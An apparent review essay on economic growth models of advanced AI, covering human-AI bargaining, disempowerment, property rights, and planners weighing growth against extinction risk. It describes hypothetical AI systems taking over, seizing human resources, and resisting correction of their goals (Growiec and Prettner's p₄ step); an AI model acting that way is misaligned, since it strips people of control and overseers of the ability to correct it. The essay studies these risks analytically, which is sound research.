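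In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models this gap between avoiding war and being as well off as before. People and AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x. AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, so people match their earlier standard of living if x is at least 1/s. If s is 10, they need a tenth of the resources.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. With their help it produces κ(1 − x), where κ measures its capability. Without them it could use all the resources but would produce only θκ, where θ measures its independence and runs from 0 to 1. It gains from keeping people only if

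1 − x > θ

When s is 10, people need 10% of the resources. An AI that could produce 95% of its full output alone (θ = 0.95) will give up at most 5%, half of what they need. Trade can leave both sides better off than they were without each other only if θ is below 0.9. This limit can be lower still, because people's share must also be large enough to sustain the work they do for the AI. The capability κ cancels out, so in this calculation more capable AI endangers people only if it also depends on them less.

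People could also threaten to destroy some of the AI's output. If the AI is fully independent, Mohseni shows that people can keep their earlier standard of living only if they can destroy more than a fraction 1/s of what it could produce, or 10% in this example. A sabotage campaign that destroys 20 units of output meets this condition when the AI could produce 100 units, but not when it could produce 1,000. Meeting the condition shows only that an acceptable deal exists. The bargain the two sides reach also depends on what each would lose if talks failed.

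Once people have lost both kinds of leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. If the AI always has a use for more resources, and gets more value from them as it becomes more capable, the care people need from it approaches perfect alignment. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would then work only for a limited period.

Mohseni assumes that people's leverage fades rather than deriving it from the model. New tasks for people might keep appearing, and AI would then still need them. Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if people can't threaten the AI and have nothing it wants, but less so if they occupy land or use energy that it could use for something else.

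### Losing property by lawful means

People could lose what they own without any attack, because the law that defines property can change. For example, a land tax equal to the full rent would leave landowners with a legal title but no income from it. Growth models with a government usually assume that it acts for the population, but actual governments have served people partly because they needed those people.

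In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores what a human elite might do if it no longer needed everyone else. He sets aside AI that escapes human control, and presents his scenario as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. In the past, owners of capital needed workers, and states needed soldiers and taxpayers. During industrialisation, workers could threaten revolution, and governments responded by extending the vote and providing public education and welfare. If AI and robots supply the labour and the military power, elites lose their reason to maintain these institutions or to pay for a universal basic income.

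Military technology has previously changed which people a state needs. Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, highly skilled swordsmen who lost their position in the nineteenth century because conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. Rifles made large numbers of ordinary people valuable to the state, but robot soldiers could make them less valuable.

Carvalho expects AI companies to gain political power along with market power. Governments that wanted growth and feared foreign rivals might exempt these companies from ordinary rules, and the companies might then absorb much of the economy. They could pressure a whole country by withholding their systems, as strikers pressure an employer by withholding their labor. People might also stop learning to do what AI does better, which would make them even easier to replace. Carvalho thinks GDP could shrink in this scenario, whereas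 growth models with full automation usually predict a boom.

His remedies include competition policy that protects consumers and also limits control over the economy, legislatures with some members chosen by lot, and national AI systems for countries outside the United States. They need political support while most people still have influence. Rule by an AI-owning elite isn't an AI takeover, but most people's savings would be no safer than after one.

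*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss that needs no ruling elite. States respond to citizens partly because citizens pay taxes, staff the administration and serve in the army and police, and can refuse to do so. If a state gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike threatens most of its budget. If it later gets 95% from AI companies, a strike threatens at most 5%. AI police and officials would also obey orders that human ones might refuse. People could keep the right to vote while governments depended less on their cooperation.

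Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic, cultural and political changes would reinforce one another. Businesses that relied on AI would lobby for laws that favored them, those laws would increase their share of the economy, and governments would depend on them even more. AI would also draft more of the rules and make more official decisions, until people could no longer follow how the state made its decisions. Nobody has to intend this result, and each step may look more efficient than the last.

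States funded by oil offer a rough test of this argument, because they also need little tax from their citizens. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most people live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care.

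The evidence on political power is more relevant, but it is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found, using data from 113 states, that states more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and reported in 2011 that resource wealth did not make them more authoritarian. They argued that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one while saving much of the oil income in a public fund.

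Oil states therefore suggest that a government can keep paying people it doesn't tax, and that institutions in place before the wealth arrives may survive it. They are weaker evidence that people keep political power. The comparison may also be too reassuring, because the rulers of oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can turn against them. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a tax on the use of AI models while they still have an incentive to. Such a law would help as long as people could stop a later government from repealing it.

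### Would AI systems want secure property?

AI systems might protect human property because they would want the same protection for themselves. According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could then retire on income from what they own. AI systems that invest, trade and specialise would need to know that others would not seize their gains. A majority that took people's property might later take the property of a minority of AI systems.

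When people own only a little, AI systems can lose more than they gain by taking it. Suppose AI systems own 99 units and could seize the one unit that people own, which would make them about 1% richer. If the seizure raised their yearly risk of losing their own property by a tenth of a percentage point, and they discounted the future at 5% a year, their holdings would lose about 2% of their value, so they would do better to leave people alone. At a discount rate of 30%, the loss would be only about 0.3%, and they would gain from the seizure.

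Portugal's history gives this reply some support. The Inquisition confiscated all the property of those it convicted, many of whom were merchants of Jewish descent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* quotes the historian Pieter Emmer, who explains that foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants in general, because they couldn't recover loans from debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned. But the confiscations continued despite the harm to trade, because the Inquisition profited from them and the king could do little to stop it.

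The reply also assumes that taking human property would make AI owners feel less safe. Dominant groups have often protected their own property while taking that of others. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that private buyers couldn't get valid title to land directly from Native American nations, only through the federal government. Settlers' titles were secure enough to support a thriving land market, even as Native American nations lost almost all their land. AI systems could similarly protect their own property but not that of humans, and they might agree on such a rule more easily than people do.

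Secure property rights would also not determine who makes the law, so AIs could take over without stealing anything. Hanson's retired humans could live on their investments for centuries and still have no say in the rules, the taxes or how anything they don't own is used.

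## Catastrophe as a probability: models that weigh growth against extinction

Economists who include an AI catastrophe in a growth model usually keep the standard equations and add a probability that everyone dies. They have to supply that probability themselves, but they can then calculate how much risk a given amount of growth is worth, or how much a society should spend on safety.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

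Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption at the rate g and brings an extinction hazard rate of m, the probability per year that humanity dies out. After T years, consumption per person is c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that people are still alive is e^(−mT). For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c for ever. A social planner chooses T to maximise

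e^(−mT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

v(c) ≤ g/m, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and the hazard is 1% a year, g/m is 10, and the planner should run the AI until v reaches 10.

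How much richer people must become for that to happen depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ū + log c when η is 1

In these models, the parameter η measures both how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as consumption rises and how averse people are to risk. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes the utility of being alive positive.

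When η is 1, v equals ū + log c, so log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, with a 33% chance of extinction over that time. When η is 2, v equals ūc − 1. If today's consumption is 1, ū must be 7 to make v equal 6, and v reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57. The planner then runs the AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. When η is 3, the planner runs the AI for 2.4 years and accepts a 2% chance.

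If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/m is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of η. Jones calls both hazards "completely made up", yet a planner with η at 1 should use AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1% and not at all if it is 2%.

### The ceiling on utility

When η is above 1, utility can never exceed ū. In Jones's example with η at 2, an average American has a utility of 6. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, while extinction would lower it to zero, so no amount of growth can make up for a large chance of extinction. When η is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and enough consumption can outweigh almost any risk.

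Jones shows this in a second model, in which society either adopts AI or does not, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest probability of extinction that the planner would accept.

| What AI offers | η just above 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
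| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When η is 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, raises it by 24 points. Longer lives have a larger effect because each additional year adds its own utility, while additional consumption can only raise the utility of existing years up to a ceiling.

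This part of the result depends heavily on how much weight the planner gives future generations. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that distant generations count for much more, the acceptable risk at η = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite consumption, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the planner counts the extra years that all those generations would live. Many people would doubt the planner's calculation before accepting a risk that high.

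### Why two models with the same ceiling disagree

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about an AI takeover. Without one, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. After one, an aligned AI makes it grow by 30%, but a misaligned AI causes immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, their planner would tolerate a probability of misalignment of about 45% if η is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 and 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text at one point prints the middle figure as "0.0028%", but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

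At η = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction for slower growth than this, more than 4,000 times the risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts. The risks differ because the two models start people at different distances from the maximum possible utility. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of subsistence and set utility to zero at subsistence. They do not report the starting multiple, but a value of about 47,000 reproduces their results. At η = 1.5, that gives a starting utility of 1.99 out of a maximum of 2, so even limitless growth could raise utility by only about half a percent.

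That starting point implies a very high value of life. When η is 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure of $40,000 a year. When η is 2, it is worth nearly $2 billion. The last column below uses Growiec and Prettner's formula and growth rates, but sets initial consumption so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

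| Risk aversion, η | Risk tolerated in Growiec and Prettner's table | Risk tolerated if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

In the last column, bounded utility still makes the planner more cautious, but by much less. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion therefore depends on more than a realistic degree of risk aversion. For a planner to avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe, people must also already be so well off that further growth would add almost nothing to their welfare.

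Discounting can make guaranteed extinction acceptable if it comes late enough. With η at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would choose takeover and 30% growth even if everyone were sure to die 196 years later. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 makes up 0.28% of the value of a constant stream of utility, which equals the immediate risk of extinction the planner would accept. With η at 1, 42 years would be enough. But if the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner with η at 1.5 never chooses takeover.

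### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes the development of advanced AI as given, because companies are building it without a planner's permission. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

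Being willing to pay for safety does not mean that money can buy it. Jones writes the probability of extinction as a function of spending x:

p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀ e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is p₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α measures how quickly that removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the main example, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The danger arrives after ten years.

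The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for those ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP. If it is 0.1%, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar buys too little safety. These figures leave out the value of future generations. Counting future people equal in number to today's population raises the best amount from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

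Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal spending on safety research averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. The case for spending something is therefore fairly robust if safety research works, but how much each dollar reduces the risk is as much a guess as the size of the risk.

Growiec and Prettner leave effectiveness out and calculate what complete safety would be worth. With η at 1, their planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the remaining eighth grows by 30% a year in their example and would return people to today's standard of living after about seven years.

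### A hazard that people can lower as they get richer

In the models above, stopping AI ends the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that is already dangerous, because technologies such as nuclear weapons exist. Their planner can consume at most A, the level of technology, which grows at a constant rate. The planner consumes the fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by forgoing dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

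m = k A^α x^β, with β greater than both α and 1

Since consumption C is Ax, the hazard m also equals k C^β / A^(β−α). At a given level of technology, the hazard rises with consumption and falls with safety effort. When α is 1 and β is 2, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and people consume the same fraction x as before. If they instead keep consumption constant and put everything extra into safety, x halves and so does the hazard.

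Poor societies in this model accept the danger because they badly need more consumption and have less to lose. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner eventually holds back a growing fraction of output. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and later falls as a country develops.

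Humanity can survive for ever only if the hazard falls fast enough. A hazard of 0.1% a year that shrinks by 0.4% a year adds up to 0.25 over all future time, which leaves a 78% chance of never dying out. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and makes extinction certain in the end, because its total grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that under the best policy the total hazard is finite only if η is above 1. The ceiling on utility matters again here, because people who could always gain a great deal from more consumption would never give up enough of it to keep the total finite.

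In their simulation, η is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65%. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, although technology allows 2%, because safety takes an ever larger share.

If a sudden advance moved this economy ten years ahead, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years on the way to the safer period. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

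This argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. When each invention carries its own risk, inventing faster brings the same risks closer together in time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that without a policy response, faster progress can then raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much riskier it is to make several advances at once. In Jones's model, the speed of progress doesn't affect total risk, and only stopping reduces it. AI could involve both kinds of danger, since both training a more capable system and running it for years may be risky.

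Two models apply this distinction to AI and let safety research reduce both kinds of danger. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a slower pace means more months at each level of capability, which adds to the danger from having the technology but also gives safety researchers more time. Which effect is larger in the model depends on the hazard and the productivity of safety research, not on people's preferences. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar hazard of "catastrophic failure or loss of control". In its example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%.

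### What interest rates could reveal

If investors expected AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction, their expectations should affect interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument using the household's saving rule from the standard model. With an extinction hazard added, the rule gives a real interest rate of

r = ρ + m + ηg

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. Both expectations make savings scarcer and raise the interest rate. Suppose ρ is 1%, η is 1.5 and people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year. The interest rate is then 4%. If they instead expect growth of 10%, it rises to 16%. If they still expect 2% growth but also a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 9%.

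Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred from low long-term real interest rates in early 2023 that financial markets were not expecting AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction within about 30 years. Their inference has an advantage over surveys because it uses prices that people back with money. Although nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end, someone who was sure of it could still gain by borrowing now and spending the money before then.

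The same rule gives a different result for a loss of control that people survive. Suppose households expected AI systems to take over peacefully and human consumption to shrink by 2% a year. They would save more to prepare, and the rule gives an interest rate of −2%. Heavy borrowing to build data centres might push the rate back up. A low interest rate is therefore evidence against an expected boom or an expected extinction, but not against an expected takeover that leaves people alive and poorer.

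### Where the probabilities come from

No model in this group derives its probability of catastrophe from the behaviour of AI systems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner come closest, because the hazard in their model responds to policy, but they choose the constant k so that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* starts from a scenario with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The remaining 25% probability of survival corresponds to a total hazard of log 4, or 1.39. Research that halved the hazard throughout would lower the probability of catastrophe to 50%, and halving it again would lower it to 29%. These results are only as reliable as the assumed 75%.

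Expert opinion does not narrow the range much. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates from 0% to almost 100%, nearly all of them above the 0.28% their planner would accept.

These models are most useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could disagree about whether to build the AI if one thought η was 1 and the other thought it was 3, or if only one expected AI to cure diseases. They could also share the same values but disagree because one expected a hazard of 1% a year and the other 2%, though a model that takes the hazard as given cannot help settle that dispute.

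### One planner for everyone

Using a planner who represents an average person leaves out disagreements about the risk. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich people, because additional consumption is worth more to them. With η at 2 and a hazard of 2% a year, the average American in the example would refuse to run the AI. Somebody who consumes half as much would want to run it for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. Somebody who consumes twice the average would refuse even at a hazard of 1%. They cannot each choose their own level of risk, since extinction would kill all of them.

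The planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. For any one person, the risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. Growiec and Prettner add the evolutionary reason that a family can guard against individual deaths by having more children, but not against the death of everybody.

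In practice, nobody is in the planner's position. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and think such people are unusually willing to take risks or feel that competition forces them to. A company that keeps the profits from another year of AI, but bears only a small part of the danger, would run the system for longer than Jones's planner. Jones concludes that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and suggests studying a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. So the planner's answer can serve as a standard for judging policy, but it is little help in predicting what will happen.

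### Surviving without control

Growiec and Prettner are unusual in separating takeover from catastrophe. They divide the path to "doom" into four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁, takes over with probability p₂, and is misaligned with probability p₃. If it starts out aligned, it may still be unable to correct its goals when circumstances change, with probability p₄. It might, for example, resist a change of course after its factories turned out to be poisoning people. The total is

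p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is 0.5, the two terms are 12.5% and 6.25%, and p(doom) is about 19%. The formula also shows that p(doom) is a poor guide to the probability of a takeover, which is p₁p₂. The table gives that probability for three of the examples that Growiec and Prettner construct to match published estimates of p(doom).

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Takeover | Takeover that ends well |
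| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 80% | 65% |

The last row has the lowest p(doom) and by far the highest probability that people lose control. Most of the probability of losing control comes from Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, in which a benevolent AI runs everything. Their definition of doom includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and their welfare calculations assign both a value of zero, as if people who had lost all power were dead. The same calculations subtract nothing when people lose power to a benevolent AI.

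People might also survive a takeover and live modestly but have no control, an outcome between these extremes. To add it to Growiec and Prettner's model, one can replace extinction with a takeover that keeps human consumption at today's level forever. With η at 1.5, the planner who rejects a 0.3% chance of extinction would accept up to a 73% chance of this outcome in return for a 27% chance of 30% growth. If the takeover permanently halved consumption from today's level, the planner would still accept a 49% chance of it. These odds seem reckless only if control matters apart from consumption, and the planner gives it no separate weight.

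Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count a permanent loss of human welfare as a catastrophe only if it is as complete as extinction, so a comfortable life under AI rule would not qualify. Their optimism about growth assumes that somebody who cares about human survival continues to choose how much consumption to give up for safety. If nobody gave up any, an annual hazard of 0.1% that grew by 2% a year would leave only a 7% chance of surviving the next 200 years. A richer society is safer in their model because it can more easily give up consumption to restrain its technology, but after a takeover it could do this only if the AI agreed.

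A modeller could count loss of control as a harm in itself by subtracting something from utility after a takeover. The amount would be hard to choose. Economists infer the value of a life from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, but no comparable market shows what people would pay to keep a say in how their civilisation is run.

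## Whether the omissions change the models' conclusions

Every growth model leaves out most of the economy, so omitting AI takeover matters only if including it would change the model's conclusions. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit argues that omissions of this kind usually matter when AI is advanced enough. He thinks most such models leave their readers more confused than readers who admit they don't know what will happen.

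### Kulveit's argument

To build a model, economists reduce an extremely complicated world to something like ten numbers and a few equations. In Kulveit's view, nearly all the difficult thinking goes into choosing what to keep. Solving the equations is comparatively easy, and economists usually get it right. Anyone checking whether a paper's conclusion is true should therefore look mainly at its assumptions and concepts.

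Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a model that the economists Jones and Tonetti fitted to several decades of data on automation. Under some assumptions about AI, growth passes 20% a year and heads towards infinity, and under others it continues as usual. Debate has done little to settle which assumptions are right. In a 2022 tournament, 89 people with excellent forecasting records gave a median probability of 5% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while 80 AI experts gave 25%. After the two groups read each other's arguments, the forecasters lowered their estimate to 2.5% and the experts kept theirs.

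Kulveit also suspects that economists often reach a conclusion by intuition and then choose assumptions that lead to it. There are so many possible models that someone with different intuitions could have derived a different conclusion just as rigorously. He gives no evidence of how often economists do this, and modellers do sometimes correct their intuitions by working through the mathematics. Epoch AI expected its GATE model to produce explosive growth, but not growth above 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* works through models in which automation shrinks the economy, and concludes that the conditions they need are probably too unrealistic.

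Kulveit's last premise is that advanced AI would break several assumptions at once. Besides those about consumers, preferences, capital and property, he names two about the structure of markets. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist because it is sometimes cheaper to organise work internally than to buy it on the market. AI could lower the cost of both, so it is hard to predict whether firms would grow, shrink or stop being distinct. Modellers of competition also need to count the competitors, which could be difficult with AI. If ten thousand copies of one AI system each ran a shop, they might compete like ten thousand shopkeepers or set prices together like a monopolist.

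Many of these assumptions are so basic that papers never state them, and economists can overlook them even when they check a paper's assumptions carefully. The Economic Forces reply to Trammell and Patel lists the complications in scenarios like theirs but doesn't include whether the owners will be human. The list covers substitution between machines and workers, depreciation, unequal returns on investment, who ends up bearing a tax, and cooperation between countries.

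### Multiplying ten assumptions

Kulveit calls a consideration crucial if it could reverse a result. He imagines an analysis that takes the most common view on each of ten crucial considerations, where each view has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so he concludes that the analysis has basically no practical relevance.

The arithmetic is correct if the ten assumptions are independent and a single false one would overturn the conclusion. Otherwise, the answer changes a great deal.

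| Conditions | Probability that the conclusion stands |
| --- | --- |
| Independent, each 60% likely, any failure overturns the conclusion | 0.6% |
| The same, but each 90% likely | 35% |
| Each 60% likely, but they tend to hold or fail together | 33% |
| Independent, each 60% likely, but only one failure in five overturns the conclusion | 43% |

The third row is based on a 55% chance that people keep AI under control. If they do, each assumption has a 95% chance of holding, and if they don't, about a 17% chance. Each assumption is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about a third. Some dependence of this kind is plausible, because an AI that nobody controlled could own capital, spend income, ignore instructions and take property, and several assumptions would then fail for the same reason.

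Dependence between the assumptions can also lower the probability that all ten hold. Kulveit points out that some economists combine conflicting assumptions. For example, they rely on comparative advantage, which requires an AI's time to be scarce, but treat AI as something anyone can copy. If two of the ten assumptions can't both be true, that probability is zero.

The conclusion can also be right despite errors in the assumptions, so a figure of 0.6% doesn't mean that it is almost certainly false. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and each error reverses it, two errors cancel out. With ten assumptions that are each wrong 40% of the time, the number of errors is even almost exactly half the time, so the analysis would be right about as often as a coin toss. This fits Kulveit's claim that such work is uninformative better than his 0.6% figure does.

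When a reader asked for examples, he also gave rough odds that the central assumptions hold in two works, about one in a thousand for Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect and one in a hundred for Trammell and Patel's essay. These are personal judgements, and he didn't derive them from the calculation.

Long lists of conditions count against forecasts of dramatic change as well. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, name five that must all hold for growth to exceed 10% a year within the next 10 to 15 years:

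- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- Spending on the automated goods stays high.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

If five independent conditions each had a 60% chance of holding, all five would hold about 8% of the time. Moll and Imas don't assign probabilities to the conditions, but they have bet that annual growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% every year through 2033. A detailed story of AI takeover also needs many steps, but people could lose control in several ways, and each additional way makes takeover more likely.

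### Forecasts that survive AI consumers

One reader of Kulveit's essay asked which models give the wrong answer once some AI systems are consumers, or once AI influences what people want. The reader thought that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share would still hold in either case.

The labour share is the same whether the rest of the income goes to people or to AI systems. AI consumers could even make fast growth more likely. Moll and Imas's third condition for fast growth is doubtful if most people have lost their wages, but AI systems with their own incomes could buy the output.

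Kulveit answered with critiques of Acemoglu and of Trammell and Patel. The reader thought the critique of Trammell raised only two possibilities, that AI might be misaligned and that law, markets and democracy might break down, and that a short disclaimer would cover both. Kulveit replied that in a debate about distribution, one also has to say whom the AI is aligned with. His example was the AI-run foundation described earlier, which obeys its founder but pays no income to people. The reader agreed that this was complicated but said that AI investors could still work for human clients, and that an AI needs only minimal alignment to hand over the money it makes.

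The omissions affect some conclusions more than others, because different conclusions depend on different assumptions. Forecasts of output depend mainly on what machines can do, how fast investment adds machines and what else becomes scarce. GATE's growth forecast, for instance, would hardly change if AI systems owned the chips and invested as much as households do. Conflict, which uses up resources, and the amount of competition would affect output more.

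*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) replaces the usual competing firms with a single firm that is the only seller and the only employer. The firm can combine its capital with workers or have AI run the capital alone. With Barkan's numbers, the firm at first produces about 95 units and pays 43 of them in wages, which leaves 52 before the cost of capital. Once AI can produce 57 units with the same capital and no workers, the firm employs nobody, because it then keeps 57 units instead of 52. Output falls by 40% and recovers only if AI keeps improving. Barkan says the model is too simple to describe a real economy, which would have some competition. But it shows that an output forecast can fail because of an assumption unrelated to AI's goals.

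Wage forecasts depend on the same things and on competing demand for resources. Restrepo's result that wages settle at the value of the computing that people's work saves could still hold if AI systems bought computing for their own purposes. Their demand would raise the price of computing, and therefore wages, but it could also raise the price of energy and anything else that people and machines both need. A correct wage forecast might then not show what people could afford.

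*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes forecasts for a much shorter period. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15% a year, the labour share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. We can forecast wages in this scenario without knowing who receives the other 55% of income, but we would need to know that to say how well people live.

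Claims about human welfare therefore depend on the assumption that people receive the gains. Jones's planner, for example, would run a dangerous AI only if annual consumption growth were at least 6 times the annual extinction risk, so the planner would accept 10% growth at a 1% risk. If output grew by 10% but AI systems kept most of the gain, human consumption might grow by only 2%, and at the same risk the planner would not run the AI.

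Advice on taxes and redistribution needs the most assumptions. The adviser has to forecast output and its distribution, and assume a government that serves people and can make owners pay. Trammell and Patel's tax on capital would raise little if it reached only human owners and AI systems held most of the capital. If people received a tenth of capital income, a 50% tax on that income would raise 5% of all capital income instead of 50%. Barkan adds that redistribution can't make up for a fall in total output.

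### The case for partial models

In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik defends models that leave things out. According to a review in Evonomics, he sees simplification as a strength because it isolates one mechanism from everything else. He thinks realism matters only for "critical" assumptions, meaning those that would substantially change the conclusion if they were made more realistic. This is close to Solow's test for a crucial assumption.

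A review from the Cato Institute uses the minimum wage as an example. Suppose a factory employs ten people at $10 an hour and would have to pay everyone $11 to attract an eleventh. The eleventh worker would cost $21 an hour, $11 in wages and a dollar more for each of the others, so the factory won't hire someone whose work would bring in $15 an hour. If the law sets a minimum of $11, the factory has to pay the ten that much anyway, and an eleventh costs only $11. The minimum wage creates a job in this case, whereas in the standard competitive model it leads to layoffs. Which model applies depends on how much power employers have over wages, and economists can investigate that.

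Rodrik's defence is more demanding than Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that unrealistic assumptions do no harm as long as a model predicts well. Friedman's test is little help with advanced AI, because nobody can yet check forecasts about a fully automated economy. By Rodrik's standard, the assumption of human ownership is critical in Jones's calculation of how much risk to accept, but not in most forecasts of output.

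Rodrik also wants economists to keep many models and choose among them. *Modeling model selection in model pluralism* (Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni, 2018) describes his position as accepting several models of the same thing if each is more useful for a different purpose, and formalises his rough procedure for selecting one. According to *Philosophy of Economics Rules* (Aydinonat, 2018), this diversity is Rodrik's answer to the complaint that economists' models are too idealised.

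Choosing a model well requires checking its critical assumptions against the world. A researcher can count the employers in a town, but can't yet observe whether AI systems will own most capital. Having many models to choose from also doesn't help if they all omit the same thing. A review from the Independent Institute notes that Rodrik warns economists not to "mistake a model for the model".

Kulveit, citing Rodrik, does not object to partial models. He thinks economists can deal soundly with doubtful assumptions in two ways. They can broaden the analysis by following each important question to the next, from property to government to violence and military technology, and attaching probabilities to the possible answers. This is hard, but he considers it necessary for forecasts and policy advice. Alternatively, they can narrow the analysis to one mechanism and state clearly where the model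 stops applying.

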